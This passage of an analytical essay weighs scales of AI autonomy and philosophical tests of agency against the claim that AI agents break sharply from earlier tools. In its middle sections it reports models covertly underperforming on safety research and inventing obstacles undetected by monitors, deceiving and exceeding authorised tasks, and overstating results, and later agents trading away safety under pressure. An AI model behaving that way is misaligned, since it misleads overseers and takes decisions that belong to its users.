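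On Morris and colleagues' scale, an agent that starts work unprompted is above level 2, where the AI acts only when asked. It is less clear whether it reaches level 5, because that level assumes the AI behaves well and consults its owner when necessary, and a product's being on sale doesn't show that it does.

The other scales give little weight to who starts the work. Suppose a personal agent notices that its owner's train is cancelled and finds another. On the 1978 scale, it is at level 5 if it asks before buying the ticket and at level 7 if it buys the ticket and then tells the owner. It would get the same ratings if the owner had asked it to find a train. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the owner would be an approver in the first case and closer to an observer in the second.

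Machines also acted unprompted long before AI agents, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. But the thermostat's owner chooses the exact temperature that triggers it, whereas a personal agent might replace a cancelled train ticket even though its owner never mentioned trains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of goal complexity come closest to capturing this difference, because the top level is for systems that also set goals of their own. Replacing the ticket probably doesn't qualify, because it serves a journey the owner had already planned. Booking a holiday because the owner's emails sounded tired would be a better example of an agent setting its own goal.

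The number of accounts doesn't show how much autonomy people grant these agents. Some owners may connect only a calendar. Claude Code's users became more willing to let it act without approval as they gained experience. Owners of personal agents may do the same, but a mistaken purchase or email is harder to undo than a change to a program.

### Research with and without a person's guidance

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an example of very high capability with a person still involved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Alpöge put it in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

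Claude was therefore roughly a collaborator (level 3 on Morris and colleagues' scale) while Alpöge was guiding the approach, and closer to level 4, where the AI leads, by the end. Giving the whole project one level would hide this change, just as giving a drone's whole mission one level would hide changes in its autonomy.

Checking the proof was a separate job. Claude's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Nobody could check that much by reading it, so people decided which checks to run and computers ran them. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

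Claude had more independence in a different project. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The 11 days are running time, not a time horizon. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude was putting a known result into a form that a computer could check, whereas the less autonomous project settled an open question.

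Inventing a new method for training AI proved harder in a test that Epoch AI described in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models had to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

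Even if a company put either of the first two models in charge of such research, at level 5, it would not get a method as good as the human one. The models' reports also overstated their results. This matters more at high levels of autonomy, because a user who sees only the final report may believe an exaggeration they could have noticed by watching the experiments.

### Independence taken against instructions

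All the placements so far concern autonomy that designers or users granted. Claude Code used less than it was granted when it stopped to ask questions. Harari's story of the mercenaries is about a system that takes autonomy nobody granted it, and two reports about OpenAI's models bear on that case.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

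A level of autonomy would not have revealed that trouble. Two coding agents of the same design that need approval only for consequential steps would both be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. If the owner of the online shop asked each of them to correct the tax, one might do only that, while the other also rewrote the prices without being asked. The second agent would have made a decision that belonged to the owner, despite having the same rating as the first.

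A system that goes beyond its task may have misjudged what the task included, so the behaviour doesn't prove that it has goals of its own. It would be easier to call the behaviour disobedience if the owner had told the agent to leave the prices alone. It is unclear from the general description of GPT-6.1 Astra's failings how often it went against explicit instructions. The description does show that OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to hold back a product, and was still able to do so.

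A system can also act independently by doing less than it was told to. In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. Employees had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. Researchers then gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. It completed less of the work described as safety research, and the monitoring systems mostly failed to detect this.

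On the 1978 scale, a computer that decides what to tell the person is at level 9. OpenAI had not given GPT-6 Astra that power over its reports, but the model in effect operated at level 9 when it hid its poor work. A rater who knew only how OpenAI had set up the work would have rated it lower. The behaviour also differs from the disobedience that Mirsky recommends, which is open, like a guide dog's refusal to cross a road. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

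This is closer to Harari's mercenaries than anything in the usage records, though still a long way from a takeover. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so the comparison shouldn't assume a plan. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such gap between the two kinds of task. Two models could therefore have the same granted autonomy in the same product but differ in whether they follow instructions. A developer who replaces one with the other needs to test instruction-following again, even if the user's role stays the same.

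## Testing whether a system is an agent at all

A system can be highly autonomous without being an agent, as the Mark 24 torpedo is. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed separate tests of agency. Some classify a system as an agent or not, some measure its degree of agency, and others give results that depend on who is asking or how they describe the system.

AI researchers and philosophers also mean different things by "agent". *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, describes a tension between the two groups. AI researchers often call a system an agent without assuming that it has experiences or moral responsibility, while philosophers usually expect more of an agent.

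### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an answer on prediction. We can predict the path of a falling stone from physics, and when an alarm clock will ring from its design. A chess program's moves are much easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win and chooses its moves accordingly, a strategy Dennett called the intentional stance. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system, whether or not it "really" has beliefs and desires, if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally.

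Whether a system is an agent is a matter of degree, because assuming it has goals can help a lot or a little in predicting its behavior. It also depends on the observer. Someone with a chess program's code and unlimited time to trace it could predict its moves without assuming it has goals.

Critics worry that almost anything could pass a test for agency. We could say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was too cold, wanted it warmer, and thought that closing the switch would help. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a stricter condition, that talk of goals should unify behaviour that a mechanical description leaves unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and its physiology may show nothing that these have in common. Saying that the animal is looking for food connects them. A thermostat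 does one thing in response to one measurement, so a mechanical description already covers everything it does.

### Goal or rule: a calculation

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal that its actions serve. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each description and then applies Bayes' rule:

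P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules. This form of the formula applies when the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely.

Suppose an observer who doesn't know how the Mark 24 torpedo works watches it turn four times. The submarine is on its right, then on its left, then on its right twice, and the torpedo turns towards it every time. The observer considers three explanations: the goal of hitting the submarine, the rule "always turn right", and the rule "always turn left". Each explanation has a 10% chance of being wrong about any given turn.

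- The goal predicts all four turns, so G = 0.9⁴ = 0.6561.
- "Always turn right" predicts three of the four, which gives 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729.
- "Always turn left" predicts only one, which gives 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009.
- D is the average for the two rules, 0.0369.

The probability that the torpedo is an agent is therefore 0.6561 / 0.6930, or about 95%.

Suppose the observer thinks of a third rule, "turn towards the louder noise", which is how the torpedo actually works. This rule also predicts all four turns, so D rises to 0.2433 and the probability that the torpedo is an agent falls to 73%. The torpedo behaves as before, so the fall comes entirely from the change in the observer's list of explanations.

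A decoy would help to distinguish between the explanations. If the submarine is on the right, a noisy decoy is on the left and the torpedo turns left, the probability that the torpedo is an agent falls to 25%. But the observer could then add a second possible goal, reaching the loudest noise, which would bring the probability back up to 62%. These percentages measure how confident the observer should be that the torpedo is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

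Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible rules linked each move to the previous move and to whatever was in front of the triangle, and there were more than 100 trillion of them. The possible goals were the four balloons. In the table, a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
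|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The scores are logarithms, so a small difference in score means a large difference in probability. The straight path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The triangle that changed direction was judged an agent only because agents were allowed to switch goals. If each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent explanation would score 92.14, and the device would be the better explanation.

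A thermostat is about equally simple to describe by its rule or by its goal, so Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge". They contrast it with the part of AlphaGo that picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. Like a thermostat, this part only reacts, but its rule is a huge list of numbers, while its goal is simply to win at Go. By this test, a system can be an agent without planning.

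### Changing what an action achieves

A method that looks only at what a system does can mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and so behaves as if it were trying to stop the water. Orseau and colleagues could reply that "stays where it is" is a simpler explanation. This explanation works for a rock, but the same approach works less well for a complicated machine that happens to suit its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues add that a system with only one simple choice provides too little behaviour to compare.

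*Discovering Agents* proposes an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. The experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, which makes left the better choice, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to notice. The mouse is an agent if it switches to left, because it is then responding to what its choice achieves,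 and it is not an agent if it keeps choosing right.

A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch it on in a cold room and leave it on as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on in a warm room instead. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

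This supports the reply that the torpedo's designers made its decisions, but it also applies to some AI. Many programs learn by trial and error but stop learning before anyone uses them. If their actions began to have different effects, they would keep acting the same way until somebody retrained them. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program.

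A coding agent built on a language model is a harder case. Using it doesn't retrain the model, but the agent reads the result of each command before choosing the next. A tester could swap the effects of two commands on a spare computer. If the agent noticed and switched to the other command, it would pass the test without any help from its designers.

The test's yes-or-no answer depends on how the tester describes the situation. The tester has to label some variables as mechanisms, which govern how other variables behave, such as the slipperiness of the ice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition doesn't settle what makes a variable a mechanism. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only when the mechanisms are labelled, even though the mouse is the same either way.

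Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer. A mechanism can be a setting that stays the same over many trials, so the system has a chance to learn it. But they accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the tester includes. Their procedure can also miscount agents, because it treats a person and a robot with exactly the same goal as one agent.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. One of its eight dimensions of agency is how quickly and effectively a system adapts.

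### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. Their score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. The system doesn't have to be good at reaching the goal, because the prediction can allow for mistakes.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese is therefore that the mouse will go towards it with a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of that prediction minus the logarithm for a coin toss:

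0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

The score depends on the task as well as the system. When MacDermott and colleagues tested programs that moved around a small grid, the best possible program scored 37.8 if its goal was a single square, but only 21.4 if the goal covered two. A larger goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was trying to. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so it is hard to compare the scores of a mouse in a maze and a coding agent.

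A tester must also choose what the goal could be about. Any program that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score if its goal can be to produce exactly the outputs it produces. Measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness by the text it writes would therefore reveal little. A low score may only mean that the tester missed the real goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and its run doesn't show which. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to look for it as any other. Every possible behaviour then scores 0, so the mouse's score of 0 doesn't show that it isn't looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits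 the tester's model rather than a property of the system.

MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they interpret the score as evidence and accept that a system may have goals even when evidence of them is lacking. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if testers state their assumptions. So the measure may still be good enough to compare two versions of a program on the same task.

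A system can also behave well for the wrong reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with unwanted goals may still follow instructions because doing so helps it reach those goals. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects more generally that if behaviour is our only evidence of agency, it in effect becomes the definition of agency, even though it can be misleading about what happens inside a system.

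Finding a system's goals by looking inside it is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to identify from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. The result is discouraging, but the networks were very simple, so it doesn't show that researchers can never find goals inside a large language model.

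### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that all such tests depend on choices made beforehand. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and show that each one leaves something for the observer to decide. A thermostat illustrates all four:

- **It has a boundary.** The observer decides whether the thermostat includes the heater.
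- **It is the source of its own actions.** A wall doesn't knock itself down when a wrecking ball hits it. Whether the thermostat or the cold air starts the heating depends on which causes the observer includes.
- **It has a goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a way to exclude meaningless goals.
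- **It adapts.** The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule never changes. The observer decides which kind of change counts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. Once an observer has chosen one, whether a system is an agent has a yes-or-no answer, but the answer may be different in another frame. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and we can measure both.

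Physicists can calculate exactly how a speed changes from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or proved their claim. They also have no settled rule for choosing a frame, so people could pick whichever one gives the answer they want. One rule they consider, from Dennett, is to choose the frame that predicts or explains best. This would rule out a frame that gives a rock the goal of rolling downhill, because physics already predicts the rock's path. Even if frames disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, all the useful ones may agree about a rock or a person.

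Two decades earlier, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders had similarly argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent doesn't need a mind, but it must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes.

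An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it can't change its own rule. A thermostat that learns when its owner is at home is a less clear case. The owner sees its rule change from week to week, while an engineer who reads its program sees a single fixed rule for learning. The thermostat could therefore be an agent at the owner's level of abstraction but not at the engineer's.

These conditions may be too easy to meet. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three, which is a problem for anyone who thinks an octopus is one agent rather than nine. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a tentacle is an agent at one level of abstraction and part of an agent at another. They acknowledge that their approach counts more things as agents. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier prefers a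 narrower idea, that an agent is something that things can be "up to". AlphaGo would not qualify on this count, because whether to play Go was never up to it.

### Degrees above a minimum

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree but sets a minimum for counting as an agent. Dung rates systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Goal-directedness is the most basic, because a system without any goals can't plan or act for reasons. A system must have at least some goal-directedness to be an agent.

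To count as an agent at all, a system only has to seek certain states in many kinds of situation and try to maintain them when something disturbs them. A chess program qualifies, and so do bacteria, because they avoid harmful substances, but a table or a pocket calculator doesn't. Dung bases this criterion on Dennett's test but doesn't think the answer depends on the observer, because the patterns in a system's behaviour exist whether or not anybody notices them.

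More demanding forms of goal-directedness rank higher. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may be acting out of habit or because it wants the food. Experimenters can find out by making the food unpleasant and seeing whether the rat stops pressing. Kenton and colleagues' test also involves changing what an action brings about and seeing whether behaviour changes.

A system at the top of the intentionality dimension has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. If agency required reflection, a system would have to reach this level to be an agent. Dung holds that a system without reflection can still be an agent, though a more limited one.

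A critic could say that Dung assumes the conclusion. Dung takes for granted that artificial agents are possible, arguing that an account that excluded them could not describe the differences between AI systems. But someone who thinks no machine is an agent could describe those differences in other terms. Dung answers that an account should be judged by its usefulness, and that a profile is more informative than a yes or no. That is a good reason to use the profile, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks agency is more than what the profile describes.

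It is also unclear whether a thermostat meets the minimum. It keeps a room at the chosen temperature even when somebody opens a window, which seems to count as maintaining a state against disturbance. But it handles only one kind of situation, and Dung requires many. A learning thermostat that also responds to the weather and its owner's habits would be a stronger candidate.

### Accounts that require intention

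Margaryan's requirement of intention and self-reflection belongs to a stricter tradition that treats agency as a yes-or-no question and excludes present machines. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) requires an agent to have its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, an alternative course of action, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. It classes AI systems as tools because people give them their goals and any randomness in their behaviour comes from developers' choices. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work rigidly within pre-programmed objectives.

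Dung argues that an account of agency should not depend on where a system's goals come from. An employee can pursue a goal set by a manager and still act intentionally, and many human desires come from evolution rather than choice.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that even if training only reduces a program's errors, some of the program's internal states could come to work as beliefs, because having beliefs would help reduce those errors. Whether a given system has such states is then largely an empirical question.

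The requirement of a conscious decision is harder to dispute, because there is no accepted test for machine consciousness. Dung leaves consciousness out of the account partly for this reason. The stricter accounts may still be right, since a condition can be important even if it is hard to test, but they can't settle an argument about a particular machine when people disagree about whether it is conscious.

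Intention can be a matter of degree. Lassiter and Bent describe the Functional Intentionality Test, proposed by Chiappetta and Mahari in 2026 and based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It grades a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. A purely reactive system gets 0 for purpose. To score higher, a system has to keep its goal when its instructions are ambiguous or when somebody tries to divert it. Such a test could show that a system behaves as if it had intentions, but not that it makes conscious decisions.

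### Old and new machines under the same tests

The table applies the tests to an ordinary thermostat and to a coding agent that reads the results of its commands. Most of these verdicts are estimates, since nobody has run all the tests on both.

| Test or account | Kind of answer | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | A degree, relative to the observer | Barely an agent | Clearly an agent |
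| Orseau and colleagues | A probability, relative to the observer | About even | Probably high |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes or no, relative to the chosen variables | No, unless its designers count | Yes, if it adapts during the task |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A degree, relative to the chosen goal | High, if the goal is the set temperature | Depends on the goal |
| Abel and colleagues | Yes or no, relative to the frame | Either | Either |
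| Floridi and Sanders | Yes or no, relative to the level of abstraction | No | Probably yes |
| Dung | Five degrees above a yes-or-no minimum | At or below the minimum | Above the minimum |
| Accounts that require conscious intention | Yes or no | No | No |

Kenton and colleagues' test seems the most promising for Harari, because it can exclude the thermostat and the torpedo while including some AI, but at least one much older machine would probably pass it too. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, four linked electrical units that each kept a needle near the centre of its range. When Ashby reversed a connection, so that a unit pushed its needle the wrong way, the machine switched to one new setting after another until the needles were steady again. It adapted to a change in what its actions did without Ashby redesigning it. The accounts that require conscious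 intention would exclude the homeostat, but they exclude current AI as well.

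## Judging whether a continuum defeats the claim of a break

The tests of agency disagree about the thermostat and the coding agent, and several of them give degrees instead of a yes or no. Together with the levels of autonomy, this suggests a quick argument against Harari:

1. Autonomy comes in degrees.
2. If something comes in degrees, there is no break in it.
3. So there is no break between tools and agents.

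The scales support the first premise. But the conclusion is about agents, and a system can have a lot of autonomy and little agency, like Feng and colleagues' calculator agent. A critic of Harari could address this by saying that agency comes in degrees too, but the second premise would still be false.

### Vague words and boiling water

The LibreTexts textbook page *Drawing the Line* describes the mistake of arguing that two things don't differ because we can't draw a definite line between them, known as the line-drawing or continuum fallacy. For example, nobody becomes an adult overnight, but a five-year-old is clearly a child and a 50-year-old clearly isn't.

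The fallacy resembles the ancient sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so even a million grains would not be a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* applies the same reasoning to age. A one-day-old is a child, and anyone who is a child today will still be a child tomorrow, so a person who is 36,500 days old, or almost 100 years, would still be a child.

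Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) describes several answers. Some philosophers think that childhood ends on an exact day but that nobody can find out which. Others think there is no such day, and count a statement about children as true only if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line. A five-year-old is a child on both views. Most philosophers who study vagueness agree that the argument is flawed, so it can't show that there are no adults, or no agents.

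The levels of autonomy are an even weaker basis for this argument, because the paradox needs a series in which neighbouring cases hardly differ. Adding one grain to a heap changes almost nothing, but moving from level 5 to level 6 on the 1978 scale means that a person's silence counts as approval. A step that large could easily be the break between tool and agent.

Some continua also contain sharp breaks. Water at sea level only gets hotter as we heat it from 20 to 99 degrees Celsius, but at 100 degrees it boils, even though the thermometer shows nothing special about that number.

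In *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), the American philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguishes differences in degree from differences in kind. Two things differ in degree if one has more of a property that they share, as when one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind if one has a property that the other lacks, such as a backbone. A difference in kind is "superficial" if a difference in degree explains it, and "radical" if none does. Adler illustrates this with ice, water and steam. We can walk on ice but not on water, but only because their molecules move differently. Adler hesitated to call any difference in nature radical, apart from the human mind, because he expected somebody to find a difference in degree that explained it.

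A superficial difference in kind can still matter a great deal. For example, freezing can make a lake solid enough to walk on. Harari could therefore accept every scale of autonomy and still claim that AI has crossed a threshold.

A difference in kind can be trivial, though. In *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper on Adler's definitions, Judith Economos (1968) points out that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. A thermostat with a light would likewise differ in kind from one without. Harari therefore also needs to show that the property separating agents from tools is important.

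### What a claimed break needs

Harari's critics can argue that anyone who claims there is a break should say where it falls and give a reason for putting it there. This is a better argument than the one about degrees.

In *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* (2013), the philosopher Maarten Boudry retells a Norse myth in which the god Loki bets his head and loses. Loki tells the winners that they may take his head but must not touch his neck. Nobody can agree where one ends and the other begins, so he keeps both. Boudry uses the story to argue that borderline cases don't undermine the distinction between science and pseudoscience if there are clear cases of both. By the same reasoning, Harari doesn't need an exact line to say that tools and agents differ.

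But Harari also says AI is on one side of the line and every earlier technology on the other. Whether this is true depends on difficult cases such as the homing torpedo and the mortgage program, so he needs a line precise enough to classify them.

Some places to draw a line on a continuum are better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers judge a way of making a vague word precise by its simplicity, its fit with the clear cases, and its usefulness. Setting adulthood at 18 does well on all three, even though no physical change happens on that birthday. A line that made a hammer an agent would be wrong, as would a line that made 1 p.m. night, according to LibreTexts. The least arbitrary line is one where something other than the score changes, as when water reaches a certain temperature and boils.

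Mitchell and colleagues show that someone can think agency comes in degrees and still draw a line. They describe agency as a sliding scale, yet they oppose building anything at its top level. At the four lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes and runs its own code, which could open security holes that nobody foresaw. That risk is a reason to draw a safety line at the top level, though systems below it can still be agents.

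### Five possible cut-points

The table applies five possible cut-points to older machines and to the AI systems of 2026.

| Cut-point | Older machines that pass | AI systems of 2026 that pass | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person approves each action | Thermostat, autopilot, torpedo, Phalanx | Waymo's taxis, Claude Code in auto mode | Yes for each machine, but the first ones are ancient |
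| Responsibility passes to the machine | None | None | It has not happened |
| The system chooses its own subgoals | Few, if any, outside AI | Coding agents, personal agents | No |
| It works across many domains | None, unless computers count | Language models and agents built on them | Fast, but in stages |
| It acts against instructions | None, except by malfunction | Some models in some situations | Too early to say |

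Approval gives the sharpest line, because a system either needs a person's permission for an action or doesn't. But machines crossed that line far too long ago for Harari's purposes. In about 250 BC, as Mitchell and colleagues recount, Ktesibios of Alexandria invented a water clock with a regulator that kept the water flowing at a constant rate, without anyone approving its adjustments. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives modern examples in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012): a car changes its fuel mixture, a computer reallocates its memory, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, all without a person's approval. If this is the line, the first agents are more than 2,000 years old, and Claude Code changes from a tool into an agent whenever its user switches from manual to auto mode.

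No machine is yet responsible for what it does. When British law relieves a driver of responsibility, a company takes it on. Someone who uses responsibility to separate agents from tools could require only that the user not be responsible. But driverless airport shuttles met that weaker condition decades ago, since no passenger is responsible for how a shuttle drives. Legislators can make the weaker line sharp because they decide where it goes. They could also move it without changing any car's software, so its position depends more on the law than on the machine.

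The ability to choose subgoals fits Harari's claim much better. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who asks for help with a great paper for a machine-learning conference. The agent divides the task into finding highly cited papers, searching the web for information and writing an outline. Neither a thermostat nor a Mark 24 torpedo does this, since engineers had fixed every stage of the torpedo's search and attack.

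AI systems could choose their own subgoals long before language models, however. The Stanford Research Institute developed a robot called Shakey between 1966 and 1972. When told to push a block off a platform, Shakey could find a ramp, push it into place and drive up it. Shakey chose those steps itself, but only in a few specially prepared rooms. Since then, AI systems have gradually become able to handle vaguer goals and more kinds of steps. People still make most of the planning decisions in a typical Claude Code session. It is also unclear what counts as a subgoal, because even a route planner chooses which towns to drive through.

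The fourth cut-point, breadth, separates chatbots from all the older machines in the table. But it also excludes Waymo's taxis and AlphaGo, which Harari counts as an agent. A machine can also have breadth without being an agent. A printing press can print a cookery book or a legal code, and a general-purpose computer can run almost any program, but a person chooses each use.

Breadth and agency also developed separately in AI. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, a forum post written when AI systems did much less by themselves, describes them as far more general than many people had predicted but "extremely non-agentic". The writer was surprised, having expected such general ability to require agency. The change was fast by historical standards but came in stages. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT competent at only a few kinds of task.

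Acting against instructions is the cut-point closest to Harari's story of the mercenaries. But older machines also did things that nobody wanted. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired a faulty torpedo that circled back and sank it. A malfunction like this is not disobedience, so to exclude it, the cut-point would have to require that breaking the instruction serves some goal.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes behaviour that could meet this requirement. A user makes a harmless but urgent request, and the agent lacks something it needs, such as a large enough budget. The agent then gives up some safety to finish the task. The pressure comes from its own calculation that it can't finish otherwise, not from threats or tricks. GPT-6 Astra's hidden poor work on safety research is another candidate, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

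Disobedience may be good evidence of agency, but it is a poor cut-point because it makes every obedient system a tool. An employee who always follows instructions is still an agent, and a disobedient AI agent would still be one if its developers corrected its behaviour.

Harari's best option is to combine subgoals with breadth. An agent would then be a system that can turn a loosely stated goal into its own steps and carry them out, in many different fields. A good coding agent qualifies, but Shakey and the machines from before AI don't. Drawing the line there also makes practical sense, because developers can't list in advance what such a system will do. But Harari would have to give up AlphaGo, the mortgage programs and probably the armed drone as examples of agents. The line would also be blurred, since both goals and fields can be broader or narrower.

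### Whether tools can stay tools

Others defend the binary claim by accepting that systems between tools and agents are possible but predicting that they won't last, because people will keep giving them more independence.

The debate began with a proposal to deliberately stop short of building agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012 while explaining why GiveWell didn't recommend giving to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

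Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure, then reports that action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Watson, IBM's quiz program, acted as an agent when it answered aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its best answers with a score for each.

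Karnofsky expected that programmers could build even a very advanced AI as a tool, because they can usually separate the two steps. Such a tool would be safer, since a program that only reports its calculations has no reason to deceive anyone. On the 1978 scale, this would mean keeping AI at about level 3, where the computer recommends an action, however capable the AI became.

Yudkowsky replied that the second step is less simple than it sounds. A chess computer may recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason for that move is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, its users may be unable to check that the protein would work. Their approval then adds little control, even though they formally make the decision.

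Asking for understandable reports creates new difficulties, because the program must choose what to tell people, and what it tells them affects what they do. If it aimed only at accurate predictions, it might give a patient a hopeless forecast that came true because the patient gave up, while a program that aimed only at good results might say something false. Yudkowsky argued that tool AI would require much of the same safety work as an agent, but he did not claim that it was a bad idea or that any particular failure was certain.

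Yudkowsky also disputed that software is naturally a tool. He argued that most programs run without a person's approval, because getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or helps too little. We notice the programs that do need approval because we interact with them.

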